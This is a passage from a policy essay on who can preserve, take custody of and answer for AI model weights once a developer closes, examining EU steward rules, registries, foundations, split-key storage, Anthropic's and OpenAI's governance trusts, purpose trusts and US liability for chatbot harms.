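The requirement for openly shared source code is harder to apply. Legislators added those words deliberately, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Openly Shared*, because some companies share their source code less openly than open-source communities do. But nobody writes a model's weights, because a training program computes them from data. If source code means whatever a programmer needs to modify the product, the weights may be enough, since people fine-tune them directly. If it means everything needed to build the product again, it includes the training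 program and perhaps the data, which many developers keep private.

The draft guidance says that access to source code matters because people cannot modify or meaningfully reuse software without it. That reasoning supports the looser test, but for now a foundation that looks after weights alone cannot be sure that it is a steward. The final guidance of July 2026 is not legally binding, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission may publish more on how the Act overlaps with the EU's AI Act.

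### Who could be the steward of a model

If weights do qualify, hosting them counts as one of the listed forms of support, but it probably isn't enough to make a site their steward. A steward has to support specific products, and the guidance points to the organisation that publishes the software and has primary control over its releases. Hugging Face does not control the releases of most models on the Hub. It is a better candidate for steward of the software it publishes itself, such as the Transformers library. In a similar example from the draft guidance, a company is the steward of a free library because it publishes the library and uses it in a paid product.

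A laboratory does control its own releases. If it gives away one version of a model and sells a nearly identical one, it could be the steward of the free version and the manufacturer of the paid one. The Act probably does not cover the paid version if customers can use it only on the laboratory's servers. However, developers usually publish weights and move on to the next model. A laboratory that does this gives no sustained support, so it would not meet the definition of a steward and could avoid a steward's duties by neglecting the model.

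The Act places heavier and longer duties on companies that put models into their own products. CMS argues that any business that sells such a product under its own name is a manufacturer, and that fine-tuning is a strong sign of a "substantial modification", which also makes a business a manufacturer. A manufacturer must check the components it takes from others and deal with vulnerabilities for a support period that Orrick puts at five years or more for most products.

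So a software company that built the failed firm's model into an app might owe its customers repairs long after the firm had closed. That would be an improvement on the first invented case, but it may not help the clinics. The Act excludes products covered by the EU's medical device regulation. It also defines a vulnerability as a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, so a dangerous dose that appears when an ordinary patient uses the wrong phrase might not count.

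### What existing software foundations hold

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit trade association, already runs two foundations for AI software. Meta created PyTorch, a library for building and training models, and moved it in September 2022 to the new PyTorch Foundation, which took over the project's name and governance. AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia joined Meta on the founding board. The code already had a permissive licence, so anyone could use it regardless of who held the copyright. Since 2025 the foundation has also hosted other projects, including vLLM, a program that lets many people use one model at once.

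The Agentic AI Foundation followed in December 2025. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The payments company Block contributed Goose, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding programs. All three companies became top-level members, along with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Bloomberg and Cloudflare.

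In both foundations, companies pay membership fees, and those that pay the most get seats on the governing board, which controls the budget. Each project's maintainers make the technical decisions. The foundations look after names, code and standards, which cost little to keep. Neither foundation received model weights or a public cluster when it began.

This arrangement removes one risk that users of the Hub faced, because no investor can sell the PyTorch Foundation for a profit. AMD and Nvidia also each have reason to object if the other tries to make the library favour its own chips. But the companies will support the foundation only as long as they are interested in the software. A hospital that depends on PyTorch without being a member has no vote, and if the largest members all moved to a different library, the foundation would have very little money.

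Adding an archive of weights would not cost a foundation much. Storing the 30,000 most popular models on the Hub, at the rate used earlier, costs about $115,000 a year. An endowment of $2.9 million that earned 4 percent a year after inflation could pay for that indefinitely. Answering fault reports would cost more. Paying ten engineers an assumed $200,000 each would take $2 million a year, which requires an endowment of $50 million at the same return, and each engineer would still have 3,000 models to look after.

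### Registering someone who answers for the model

A foundation has to volunteer to be a custodian, but a government could instead require developers to say who is responsible for each model. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national databases of the most capable models and compares them with company registers, which require each company to name an agent who can accept legal papers. Without an agent, someone who wants to sue may not be able to start the case.

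Under the proposal, a developer would register a model before releasing it but would not need a licence. The entry would identify the developer, describe the model's size, training data, security and test results, and state whether the model was open. The developer would have to confirm or update the entry twice a year. Governments would fine non-compliant developers a percentage of their turnover, and organisations using these models would have to check that they were registered. That rule could work better than a fine against a foreign developer, because the government can enforce it against the developer's local customers.

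The registry would probably not have covered the small firm's model, since McKernon and colleagues wanted to include only models more capable than those already in use in 2024. Officials also could not use a registry to make a firm respond after it had closed. But a missed update would alert them within about six months that a model might have lost its custodian. A government could prepare for this by requiring each developer to name a successor at registration and to show that the successor had agreed and had the money to do the work.

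Parts of the idea are already in force in the EU and China. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to notify the Commission of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and the Commission must publish a list of them. A developer of such a model must appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. China, which acted before the 2024 proposal, requires companies to file many public generative AI services with its internet regulator. These rules identify the company behind a model while that company is in business, but they do not require it to arrange for a successor.

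### Ostrom's principles for weights and compute

Users could also look after a model or cluster themselves. Ostrom found eight design principles in long-lasting shared resources, and Garrido-Merchán restates them for AI. The table applies them to the published weights and the university cluster from the first section.

| Principle | Published weights | Shared cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Anyone can have a copy | Forty groups have accounts |
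| Rules that suit local conditions and link use to contributions | Users owe nothing for a copy | Groups could earn hours by supplying money, chips or labour |
| Users can help change the rules | Possible among those who maintain the model | Groups can vote on how to share the hours |
| Monitors answer to the users | Volunteers can test the model, but nobody can see how private copies are used | Logs show who used each chip and for how long |
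| Penalties start small and increase | Maintainers can refuse help but cannot take back a copy | A warning, then lower priority, then suspension |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | A panel could rule on disputed fault reports | A committee of users could hear complaints |
| Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise | Depends on the licence and on recognition of the group in law | Depends on the university and the funder |
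| Larger systems have several levels of organisation | A model's maintainers could work within a foundation | A campus could belong to a state network and a national one |

The cluster could satisfy all eight. The weights fall short on boundaries and penalties, because nobody can exclude a person who already has the file. Users could instead limit maintenance to paying members. For example, twenty hospitals might each pay $50,000 a year for engineers to test and repair a model and help the hospitals install the repaired version. Outsiders would still have the old file but would have to pay for help. The group should publish its safety warnings for everyone, since patients at hospitals that have not joined can also be hurt.

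An institution can fit the principles and still fail. Garrido-Merchán describes them as features that lasting institutions tend to share and failed ones tend to lack. Ostrom drew them mainly from groups whose members used a local resource and often knew one another, such as irrigation districts. Twenty hospitals are much more like those groups than a million anonymous downloaders are.

Shared management of the weights is also fragile if the users do not control the compute. For example, BigScience, a project with more than a thousand researchers, trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, in 2022 on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. The researchers chose the data together, published the weights and documented the work in unusual detail. But they used the supercomputer under a grant for the project, which gave them no lasting claim on its chips.

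BLOOM needs at least five chips to run, which would cost about $88,000 a year to rent at the price used earlier. Few of the volunteers could pay that, and training a successor would have required another large grant. BigScience was also an informal collaboration rather than a legal entity, so it could not have been a steward under the EU definition. BLOOM's licence forbids certain uses, so it would probably not meet the definition either.

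BLOOM was still a success as research, and anyone can download it today. Its makers set out to show that a large open collaboration could train such a model, not to provide a service for decades. A group that wanted to provide a service would need to secure compute and maintainers' pay for as long as it meant to support the model. Garrido-Merchán names the shortage of compute and free-riding, where people benefit without contributing, as limits on the whole approach.

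### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, is one of the most widely used pieces of software on the internet, yet it nearly ran out of money because so many users relied on it without contributing. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. It had been in released versions for two years.

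OpenSSL already had a named body, the OpenSSL Software Foundation. Steve Marquess, who ran it, wrote after the Heartbleed disclosure that it usually received about $2,000 a year in donations and that only one person worked on the library full time. The foundation earned most of its income from contract work, which paid for features customers wanted but not for a careful review of the old code.

A hypothetical example shows why large companies gave so little. Suppose an extra $1 million a year for maintenance would cut the yearly chance of a $500 million disaster by one percentage point. That would prevent $5 million in damage a year on average, five times its cost. But if 1,000 companies shared the damage equally, each would save only $5,000 a year, so none would pay the $1 million alone.

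Within three weeks of the disclosure, the Linux Foundation persuaded about a dozen technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, to pledge at least $100,000 a year each for three years. The money paid for full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. That initiative later grew into the foundation that now publishes the guide for EU stewards. Some users left OpenSSL for their own forks of the library. The OpenBSD developers created LibreSSL, and Google created BoringSSL.

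Having a foundation did not protect OpenSSL until the companies that relied on it agreed to fund it together. They agreed because a flaw had frightened all of them in the same week and everyone knew which software was to blame. A model that sometimes gives bad medical advice might hurt people for years without causing that kind of shared alarm. A custodian of weights would be safer if its users paid a fee that began before anything went wrong and did not expire after three years.

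### How ICANN replaced its government overseer

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) earns money from the system it looks after. It is a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system, including the root zone, the master list computers use to find .com, .org and every other domain ending. Companies that run and sell domain names pay it fees.

Until 2016, ICANN managed the root zone under a contract with the US Commerce Department. In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up its role if the people who depended on the system could agree on a replacement. The plan had to keep the system stable and could not put governments in charge. The negotiations took more than two years, and the contract ended on 1 October 2016.

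The department had rarely interfered, but ICANN knew it could lose the contract. The new arrangement needed a similar threat, so ICANN's revised bylaws created an "Empowered Community" representing network operators, domain-name businesses, ordinary users and governments. The community can reject ICANN's budget and remove its directors. A separate affiliate does the technical work, and the community can start a process to replace it.

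A non-profit custodian also needs an outside check, as the attempted sale of .org showed. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a charity, agreed to sell the organisation that runs .org to a private equity firm for $1.135 billion. Many non-profits with .org addresses objected, as did California's attorney general. The sale needed ICANN's consent under the contract for .org, and in April 2020 ICANN refused. A foundation that held model weights or a hosting site could use its contracts to give a similar veto to a body that its users elect.

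ICANN's success is only partly transferable. People accept its fees and rules because everyone on the internet needs the same list of names. A custodian of one model could not charge in this way, because nobody needs to use the same model as everyone else. The Hub is a closer match, since programs around the world request files from its default address. A body that controlled that address could probably collect a small fee from heavy commercial users.

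### One custodian or several

A single custodian would create new dangers if it succeeded. It would decide who could have the weights and when to withdraw them, and a thief would have to break into only one place. One government order could cut off every user at once, as happened with Claude Fable 5.

Published weights are not secret, so libraries in several countries can hold copies. Extra copies of closed weights protect against loss but give thieves more places to steal them from.

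Custodians can reduce both risks by encrypting the file and splitting the key. A standard cryptographic method divides a key into five shares so that any three can restore it but two give no information about it. Custodians can then store copies of the encrypted file in many places. The table is based on the assumptions that each custodian has a 10 percent chance of losing what it holds over ten years and a 5 percent chance of leaking it, that these events are independent, and that at least one copy of the encrypted file survives.

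| Arrangement | Chance that the weights are lost | Chance that they leak |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian with a full copy | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| Three custodians with full copies | 0.1 percent | 14 percent |
| Five custodians with full copies | 0.001 percent | 23 percent |
| Five custodians with shares of the key, any three of which restore it | 0.9 percent | 0.1 percent |

The split key is safer than a single custodian on both counts, but it would lose much of this advantage if all five custodians used the same flawed software or answered to the same government. It also protects the weights only in storage. Once three custodians have restored the key and loaded the model onto chips, whoever runs those chips could copy the weights.

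ICANN has used a related method since 2010 for the key that protects the root zone from forgery. It keeps the key in secure hardware at two sites in the United States. Each site has seven volunteers from the wider internet community, and at least three of them must take part before staff can use the key.

Even when several libraries hold copies of a model, someone must still issue warnings about it and decide which version is correct. The root zone is a precedent for this too, with one official list and twelve organisations running the servers that distribute copies of it. Similarly, one body could publish each model's fingerprint and known faults while the libraries stored the files. If that body became careless or partisan, the libraries could appoint another without moving any weights, though they would first have to agree to do so.

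Five custodians with a split key could also delete a model that turned out to be too dangerous to keep. If three of them destroyed their shares, the other two could never open the file. But this would work only if nobody had kept an unencrypted copy, and as with the laboratory's own archive, no test could prove that.

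## Can a trust hold the long-run interest in an AI company or its weights?

A library that agrees to store a model can later change its mind, and a foundation's board can decide to spend its money on something else. A trust makes such a promise harder to abandon, because a court can require whoever holds the property to use it as the trust's terms say. Two AI companies already have bodies meant to protect the long-run interest, a trust at Anthropic and a charitable foundation at OpenAI, but both hold rights over a company rather than over its weights.

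### How a trust works

While it was still solvent, the small firm in the first section could have transferred title to its model's weights to a trustee, along with money to maintain them. The trustee would own the weights and could sign contracts about them, but could not use them for its own profit. In an ordinary trust, the trustee holds the property for named beneficiaries. If the firm had named 20 clinics and the trustee had spent the maintenance money on itself, any of the clinics could have asked a court to make the trustee repay the money or to replace the trustee.

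A trust also keeps the property out of reach of the trustee's creditors and, once the firm has given it away, generally the firm's creditors too. But under US bankruptcy law, the estate can recover property that an insolvent company transferred for too little in the two years before it filed, and state laws often extend this period to four years. The firm would therefore have to set up the trust while business is good, when founders are least likely to plan for closing.

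If the firm had wanted to protect anyone who relied on the model, including people it had never heard of, it could have used a purpose trust, which holds property for a stated purpose instead of for named beneficiaries. But such a trust has no beneficiary who can sue to enforce it. In an 1804 case, the English judge Sir William Grant explained that "there must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance." Courts made an exception for charities, because an attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, but they refused to uphold most other purpose trusts.

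Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, has changed this by statute. Section 3556 of Title 12 of its code allows a trust for a non-charitable purpose as long as the purpose is possible to achieve. The trust document can name an enforcer, and if it doesn't, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. Without an enforcer, a trustee could let the weights decay with no legal consequences, because the firm that set up the trust would no longer exist and the clinics would have no right to complain.

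State laws also differ on how long such a trust can last. The Uniform Trust Code, which most American states have adopted in some form, limits the enforcement of most non-charitable purpose trusts to 21 years. Delaware abolished its time limit for personal property in trust in 1995 and keeps a 110-year limit only for land that a trust holds directly. Shares and model weights are personal property, so a Delaware trust could hold either forever, as long as it had money.

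### What Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust controls

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as Anthropic's main addition to the standard public benefit corporation. It is a purpose trust with the same purpose as the company.

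The trust has places for five trustees, who have experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise and no financial interest in Anthropic. A special class of shares, Class T, lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the number of these directors was to rise as time passed and the company raised more money.

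Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October, describes the company's new voting structure.

| Class of share | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of the company's profits |
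|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board's seats | None |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | General shareholder matters, with 50.1 percent of the votes, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | General shareholder matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
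| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The co-founders own only about 10 percent of Anthropic, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. While all seven remain, any four can decide every general shareholder vote.

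The trust's majority on Anthropic's board depends on a seat it doesn't fully control. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and the founders will probably control the committee. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, is to sit on it. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to choose nominees, but it exempts companies that a single shareholder controls. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic qualifies for this exemption because of the trust's own power over the board.

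So the trust can count on three votes out of seven. If the trustees and the founders disagreed on the seventh director, the seat might stay empty and the board could split evenly. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the listing. If that rule still applies, a deadlock would favour the founders.

The trust has already lost its board majority once because a seat was left empty. When Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. Then one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. By 7 October, loops found, the trustees had still not replaced him, so their appointees held three of the six occupied seats while the company was preparing to go public.

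The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. They would have to appoint directors willing to do it, and those directors would have to win a vote of the whole board.

The trust should become more powerful once most of the founders have left and their Class F share disappears. According to The Standard, the board will then divide into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms, so a hostile investor could not replace the whole board at one annual election. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. This timing suits a body meant to protect a long-run interest, though Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

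### Who can overrule the trustees or take them to court

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors do not choose them. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique from before the listing, treats this rule as a serious weakness. It also quotes the trust's lawyers, who describe the rule as "a kind of failsafe" that protects shareholders from the trustees.

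In October 2026, loops looked in Anthropic's charter for the power to override the trustees and did not find it. The charter lets Class T shares be converted into ordinary ones only if the trust agrees, so loops concluded that the power must come from the trust agreement, which was not public. A voting agreement that may restrict the trust's choice of directors was not public either. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

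The founders' 50.1 percent of the votes probably makes it hard for outside investors to abolish the trust alone. If a change needed 75 percent of the votes and the founders' votes counted, investors who held all of the other 49.9 percent would still fall well short. The founders would need only about half of those other votes. The trust is thus better protected from impatient investors than from the people who run the company. The founders may deserve to be trusted with that power, but they have a large financial stake in the company. Their shares were worth nearly $150 billion at the public offering price, although they have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

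The lawyers also explained that Anthropic can enforce the trust, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough of the company for long enough, but a patient harmed by a Claude model cannot. The most likely plaintiffs are therefore investors, who have more reason to complain that the trustees are too cautious than that they are too lax. Any plaintiff would also have to persuade a judge that the trustees had failed to balance profit and the public good responsibly, which is a vague standard.

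The listing made it easier to enforce the separate duty of Anthropic's directors to strike that balance. Delaware lets shareholders sue over it if they hold 2 percent of a public benefit corporation's shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed. At a valuation of $2 trillion, 2 percent would be $40 billion. The directors still have wide discretion. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly."

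The duty could matter a great deal in a sale. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that when Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the directors' duties to shareholders would have made it very hard to refuse such a high price, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to turn down such an offer. Anthropic's board could accept less money from a buyer that would keep Anthropic's weights more secure, while a creditor in a bankruptcy sale would have little reason to do so.

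### The OpenAI Foundation's stake and powers

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares. OpenAI valued this stake at about $130 billion. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation has a large financial interest in how the company is doing in 2040.

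Because the non-profit's property was charitable, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the change in court. They agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published these among others:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them.
- When the directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
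- The Foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards, and it can stop the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair of that committee, must not sit on the company's board.
- The attorney general must receive advance notice of significant changes to how the company is governed.

Formally, the Foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust, because it chooses the company's whole board and doesn't need a committee of founders to approve the last seat. Both attorneys general can also act if the Foundation neglects its charitable purpose. But the two boards began with nearly the same members, and a director who approves a risky release on the company's board is unlikely to object to it on the Foundation's. Two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board can question the decision, but they cannot outvote the others.

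OpenAI's history shows how hard it can be to use a power of appointment. On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board, which had full legal control, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's compute, offered to hire them. If they had gone, the board would have controlled a company with hardly any staff. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if they opposed a popular chief executive.

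An attorney general is harder to threaten in this way, but is slower and has many other charities to supervise. An elected one may also be reluctant to challenge a large employer.

OpenAI has taken the first step towards its own stock-market listing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork For IPO* (2026) describes the draft documents OpenAI submitted in June and calls the company "technically under the control of a nonprofit." OpenAI had not listed by the time Anthropic did. Because the filing is confidential, the public cannot learn from it whether the Foundation's powers would change. New shares would normally reduce the Foundation's percentage of the company, but they need not affect its right to choose the directors, which does not depend on how many ordinary shares it owns.

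The two companies made opposite choices about whether their overseers share in the profits. Anthropic's trustees earn nothing extra from a profitable but dangerous model, so they have no financial reason to ignore its risks. But they also earn nothing extra for careful work, and they have no profits to spend on their own engineers. The Foundation can afford any expert it wants, but it loses a lot of money whenever it slows the company down.

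### How long foundation-owned companies last

Foundations have controlled large companies in Denmark for more than a century. The Carlsberg Foundation dates from 1876, and other foundations control the shipping company Maersk and the drug company Novo Nordisk. A founder who gives shares to such a foundation cannot take them back. The foundation has no owners and uses the dividends for its stated purposes, and a government authority supervises it.

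*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with other Danish companies. The foundations kept their shares longer, and their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Supporters of foundation ownership often cite 40-year survival rates of about 60 percent for foundation-owned companies and 10 percent for others.

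Those rates correspond to a yearly chance of closing of about 1.3 percent for the foundation-owned company and 5.6 percent for the other. If each company discounts at 10 percent and would bear all of a $1 billion harm 15 years from now, the first section's formula gives that harm a present value of about $198 million for the foundation-owned company and about $101 million for the other. The difference is useful but modest, because both still discount the future heavily.

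Some of the gap in survival probably has nothing to do with foundations. Founders seldom give a company to a foundation in its first few years, when many companies fail. Suppose every company has a 15 percent chance of closing in each of its first ten years and a 2 percent chance in each year after that, whoever owns it. About 11 percent of new companies would then last 40 years. But if founders handed over only companies that had already lasted ten years, 45 percent of those would last another 40. Foundation-owned companies would seem about four times as likely to survive, even though ownership made no difference.

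Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing companies of the same age, size and industry, but they can't remove it entirely, because a founder who plans for the next century may also have built a more cautious company to begin with. The evidence that foundation-owned companies can last a long time is therefore stronger than the evidence that foundation ownership is the cause. Lower debt is a plausible cause, though, since a company that owes less can survive a worse year.

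Long survival is also weak evidence of safety. A foundation may keep a profitable company going for generations while the company's pollution harms outsiders. Danish foundations usually own a large share of the company's profits, so their results are more applicable to the OpenAI Foundation than to Anthropic's trust.

A foundation with votes and money can act. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28 percent of Novo Nordisk's shares but 77 percent of the votes. In October 2025, after a disagreement about how quickly to change the board, the company's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave. The foundation's chair then also became the company's chair. Earlier research by Hansmann and Thomsen had found that Danish companies owned by foundations performed better when the foundation's board kept some distance from the company's board. The Novo foundation used its power effectively,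 but by that standard it gave up some of the independence that helps an owner judge managers fairly.

### Why control of a company is not custody of its weights

Anthropic's trust owns a share in Anthropic, which owns the weights of the Claude models. OpenAI's weights also belong to the company, not the Foundation. The trust and the Foundation can influence what happens to the weights only by choosing the people who run each company.

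One provision in Anthropic's charter comes closer to custody. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares changes hands. The notice gives the trustees time to object through their directors, but no veto of their own and no right to a copy of the model.

| What happens | Anthropic's trust | The OpenAI Foundation |
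|---|---|---|
| The company sells a powerful model | Gets advance notice and can act through its directors | Can act through the directors it appoints |
| Another company buys the whole business | Its directors vote on the deal, but it receives no money | Its directors vote on the deal, and it receives its share of the price |
| The company closes with money left over | Receives nothing | Receives its share of what is left |
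| The company goes bankrupt | Receives nothing, and loses its influence if a court-appointed trustee takes over | Probably receives nothing, and loses its influence in the same way |
| The company deletes a retired model | Has no right to the file | Has no right to the file |

The last two rows matter most for retired models. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights lasts for the lifetime of the company, and neither the trust's notice nor its board seats would oblige a buyer to keep that promise. According to The Standard, Anthropic has planned for its Class T share ending up with someone who does not share its mission, in which case the directors would still have to follow the rules about the company's public benefit purpose. There is no similar provision for weights that end up with someone else.

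The Foundation at least has the means to become a custodian. It could sell a small part of its shares while OpenAI is healthy and use the money to pay for an independent archive. Anthropic's trust could not do this because its share earns nothing and the trustees cannot sell it.

### What it would take to put weights in trust

Mowshowitz's suggestion that a trust or public archive could take over a failed laboratory's weights leaves open who would appoint the trustees and who would pay them. Lawyers have developed the idea further for personal data. In *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019), Delacroix and Lawrence proposed that people could pool their legal rights over their data and give them to a trustee, who would bargain with companies on their behalf. As beneficiaries, they could sue a disloyal trustee. A trust for a model's weights would have no such obvious group of beneficiaries, since millions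 of people may have used the model and it may have harmed many others.

A purpose trust would avoid having to name all the beneficiaries. It might exist to keep a retired model's weights intact and secure, to give approved researchers access, and to delete the weights if an independent panel finds them too dangerous to keep. The deletion clause needs careful drafting, because otherwise an enforcer could sue the trustees for destroying property they were supposed to preserve.

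The same legal form could serve the interests of the model itself, if it has any. A model can't own property or sue. Animals can't either, but Delaware allows trusts for their care, with a person to enforce them. A laboratory could set up a trust to keep a model's weights and run the model for a certain number of hours each year. No court would have to decide whether the model was conscious, because the trustees would owe their duty to the trust's stated purpose, not to the model. But that purpose might conflict with public safety, so the laboratory would have to specify in the trust's terms which comes first.

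Money is the easiest requirement to estimate. At the prices assumed earlier, storing a model with a trillion weights costs $480 a year, and keeping it running costs $438,000 a year. A trust earning 4 percent a year after inflation would need about $12,000 to pay for storage forever, or about $11 million to keep the model running forever. Security and staff would add much more than $480 a year to the cost of storage, so one trust should hold many models and spread those costs across them.

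The trust should receive its money at the start, because a trust that relies on yearly payments from the laboratory will run short in the very circumstances it was created for. People who are not on the laboratory's payroll should choose the trustees' successors. For example, a university, a national library and a patients' organisation could each appoint one trustee, so that none of them could take over the trust alone.

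For trustees to protect a model's weights, the laboratory would have to give them the software that runs the model, the results of its safety tests and any later reports of faults. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the trustees of the company's existing trust, but the company wrote the assessment that comes before it. The trustees of a weights trust should have the right to inspect the evidence themselves.

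An enforcer could use the spot checks described earlier to confirm that the trustees still had every file. The enforcer would need a small budget for going to court, from a source other than the trustees. A public official might do the job better than a private person, because an office continues when its holder retires. If the purpose were research or public safety, the trust might qualify as a charity, and the attorney general could then enforce it too.

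Investors are the most likely to oppose transferring a model's weights to a trust. A laboratory's newest model may be most of what it has to sell, and lenders will not want the laboratory to give away their collateral. The laboratory could keep a licence to use the weights after transferring title, but a buyer would pay less for a licence than for ownership. Starting with retired models is more realistic, since few customers still pay for them. The laboratory might still worry that an old model would reveal its methods to competitors, but the trust could keep the weights secret for a fixed number of years.

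The terms must also prevent shareholders from amending the trust, because a future buyer of the laboratory could otherwise vote to take the models back. It would be safer to let the trustees amend details, such as where they store the files, and to require a court's approval for any change to the trust's purpose. Mistakes in the original terms would then be slower to correct, which is a good reason to begin with a few old models whose loss would not be ruinous.

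## Who is liable today when a shared model or shared compute causes harm?

A trust or a library can keep a model's weights intact, but neither can compensate a person the model has injured. That person needs to find a defendant who is legally responsible and able to pay, but many parties contribute to a shared model, and each can blame another.

Suppose that after the small firm released its model, a volunteer fine-tuned it on medical questions and uploaded the new version to the Hub under a pseudonym. A software company built that version into a dosing assistant and sold it to a clinic. The assistant runs on chips rented from a cloud company. The small firm has since closed. A nurse at the clinic happens to phrase a question in the wrong way, gets a recommended dose ten times too high and gives it to a patient, whose kidneys fail. The patient's medical bills, lost earnings and suffering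 come to $2 million.

The table shows what she would have to prove against each party in an American court.

| Party | What the patient has to prove | What would probably defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The small firm that trained the model | It was careless or sold a defective product, and the fault was already in its weights | The firm has no money left |
| Hugging Face, as host | It acted as a seller, or knew of the fault and did nothing | A federal law protects sites that host other people's material |
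| The volunteer who fine-tuned the model | Carelessness in training or testing it | Nobody knows who the volunteer is, or the volunteer cannot pay |
| The cloud company | Its chips malfunctioned, or it knew of the danger | The chips worked, and their part in the injury is too remote |
| The software company | The assistant was defective, or the company was careless in testing it | The nurse should have noticed the error, or the company is uninsured |
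| The clinic and the nurse | The nurse fell below the standard of a competent professional | A competent nurse would have trusted the assistant too |

### How US law applies to models, hosts and compute

To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that a defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a foreseeable injury. Under strict product liability, a business that sells a defective product must compensate the people the product injures, even if the business was careful. The two rules differ less for faulty designs, because many states require proof that the maker could have used a safer design.

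Strict liability covers products, and courts have usually not treated ideas and information as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* was not strictly liable to two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after relying on the book, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. The dosing assistant seems closer to a chart than to a book of ideas.

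A federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in May 2025. A mother had sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The judge let the product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas the chatbots expressed. She also allowed a claim against Google, on the theory that Google had helped build its models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court has reviewed the ruling.

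More such cases are pending. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California couple blame ChatGPT for their son's suicide. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* case file lists strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn among their claims. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on similar grounds in June 2026, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking damages and up to $10,000 per violation. By November, at least eight states had sued over ChatGPT, with allegations including dangerous medical advice, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, so the rulings may do little to settle who is liable for harm caused by a downloaded copy of a model.

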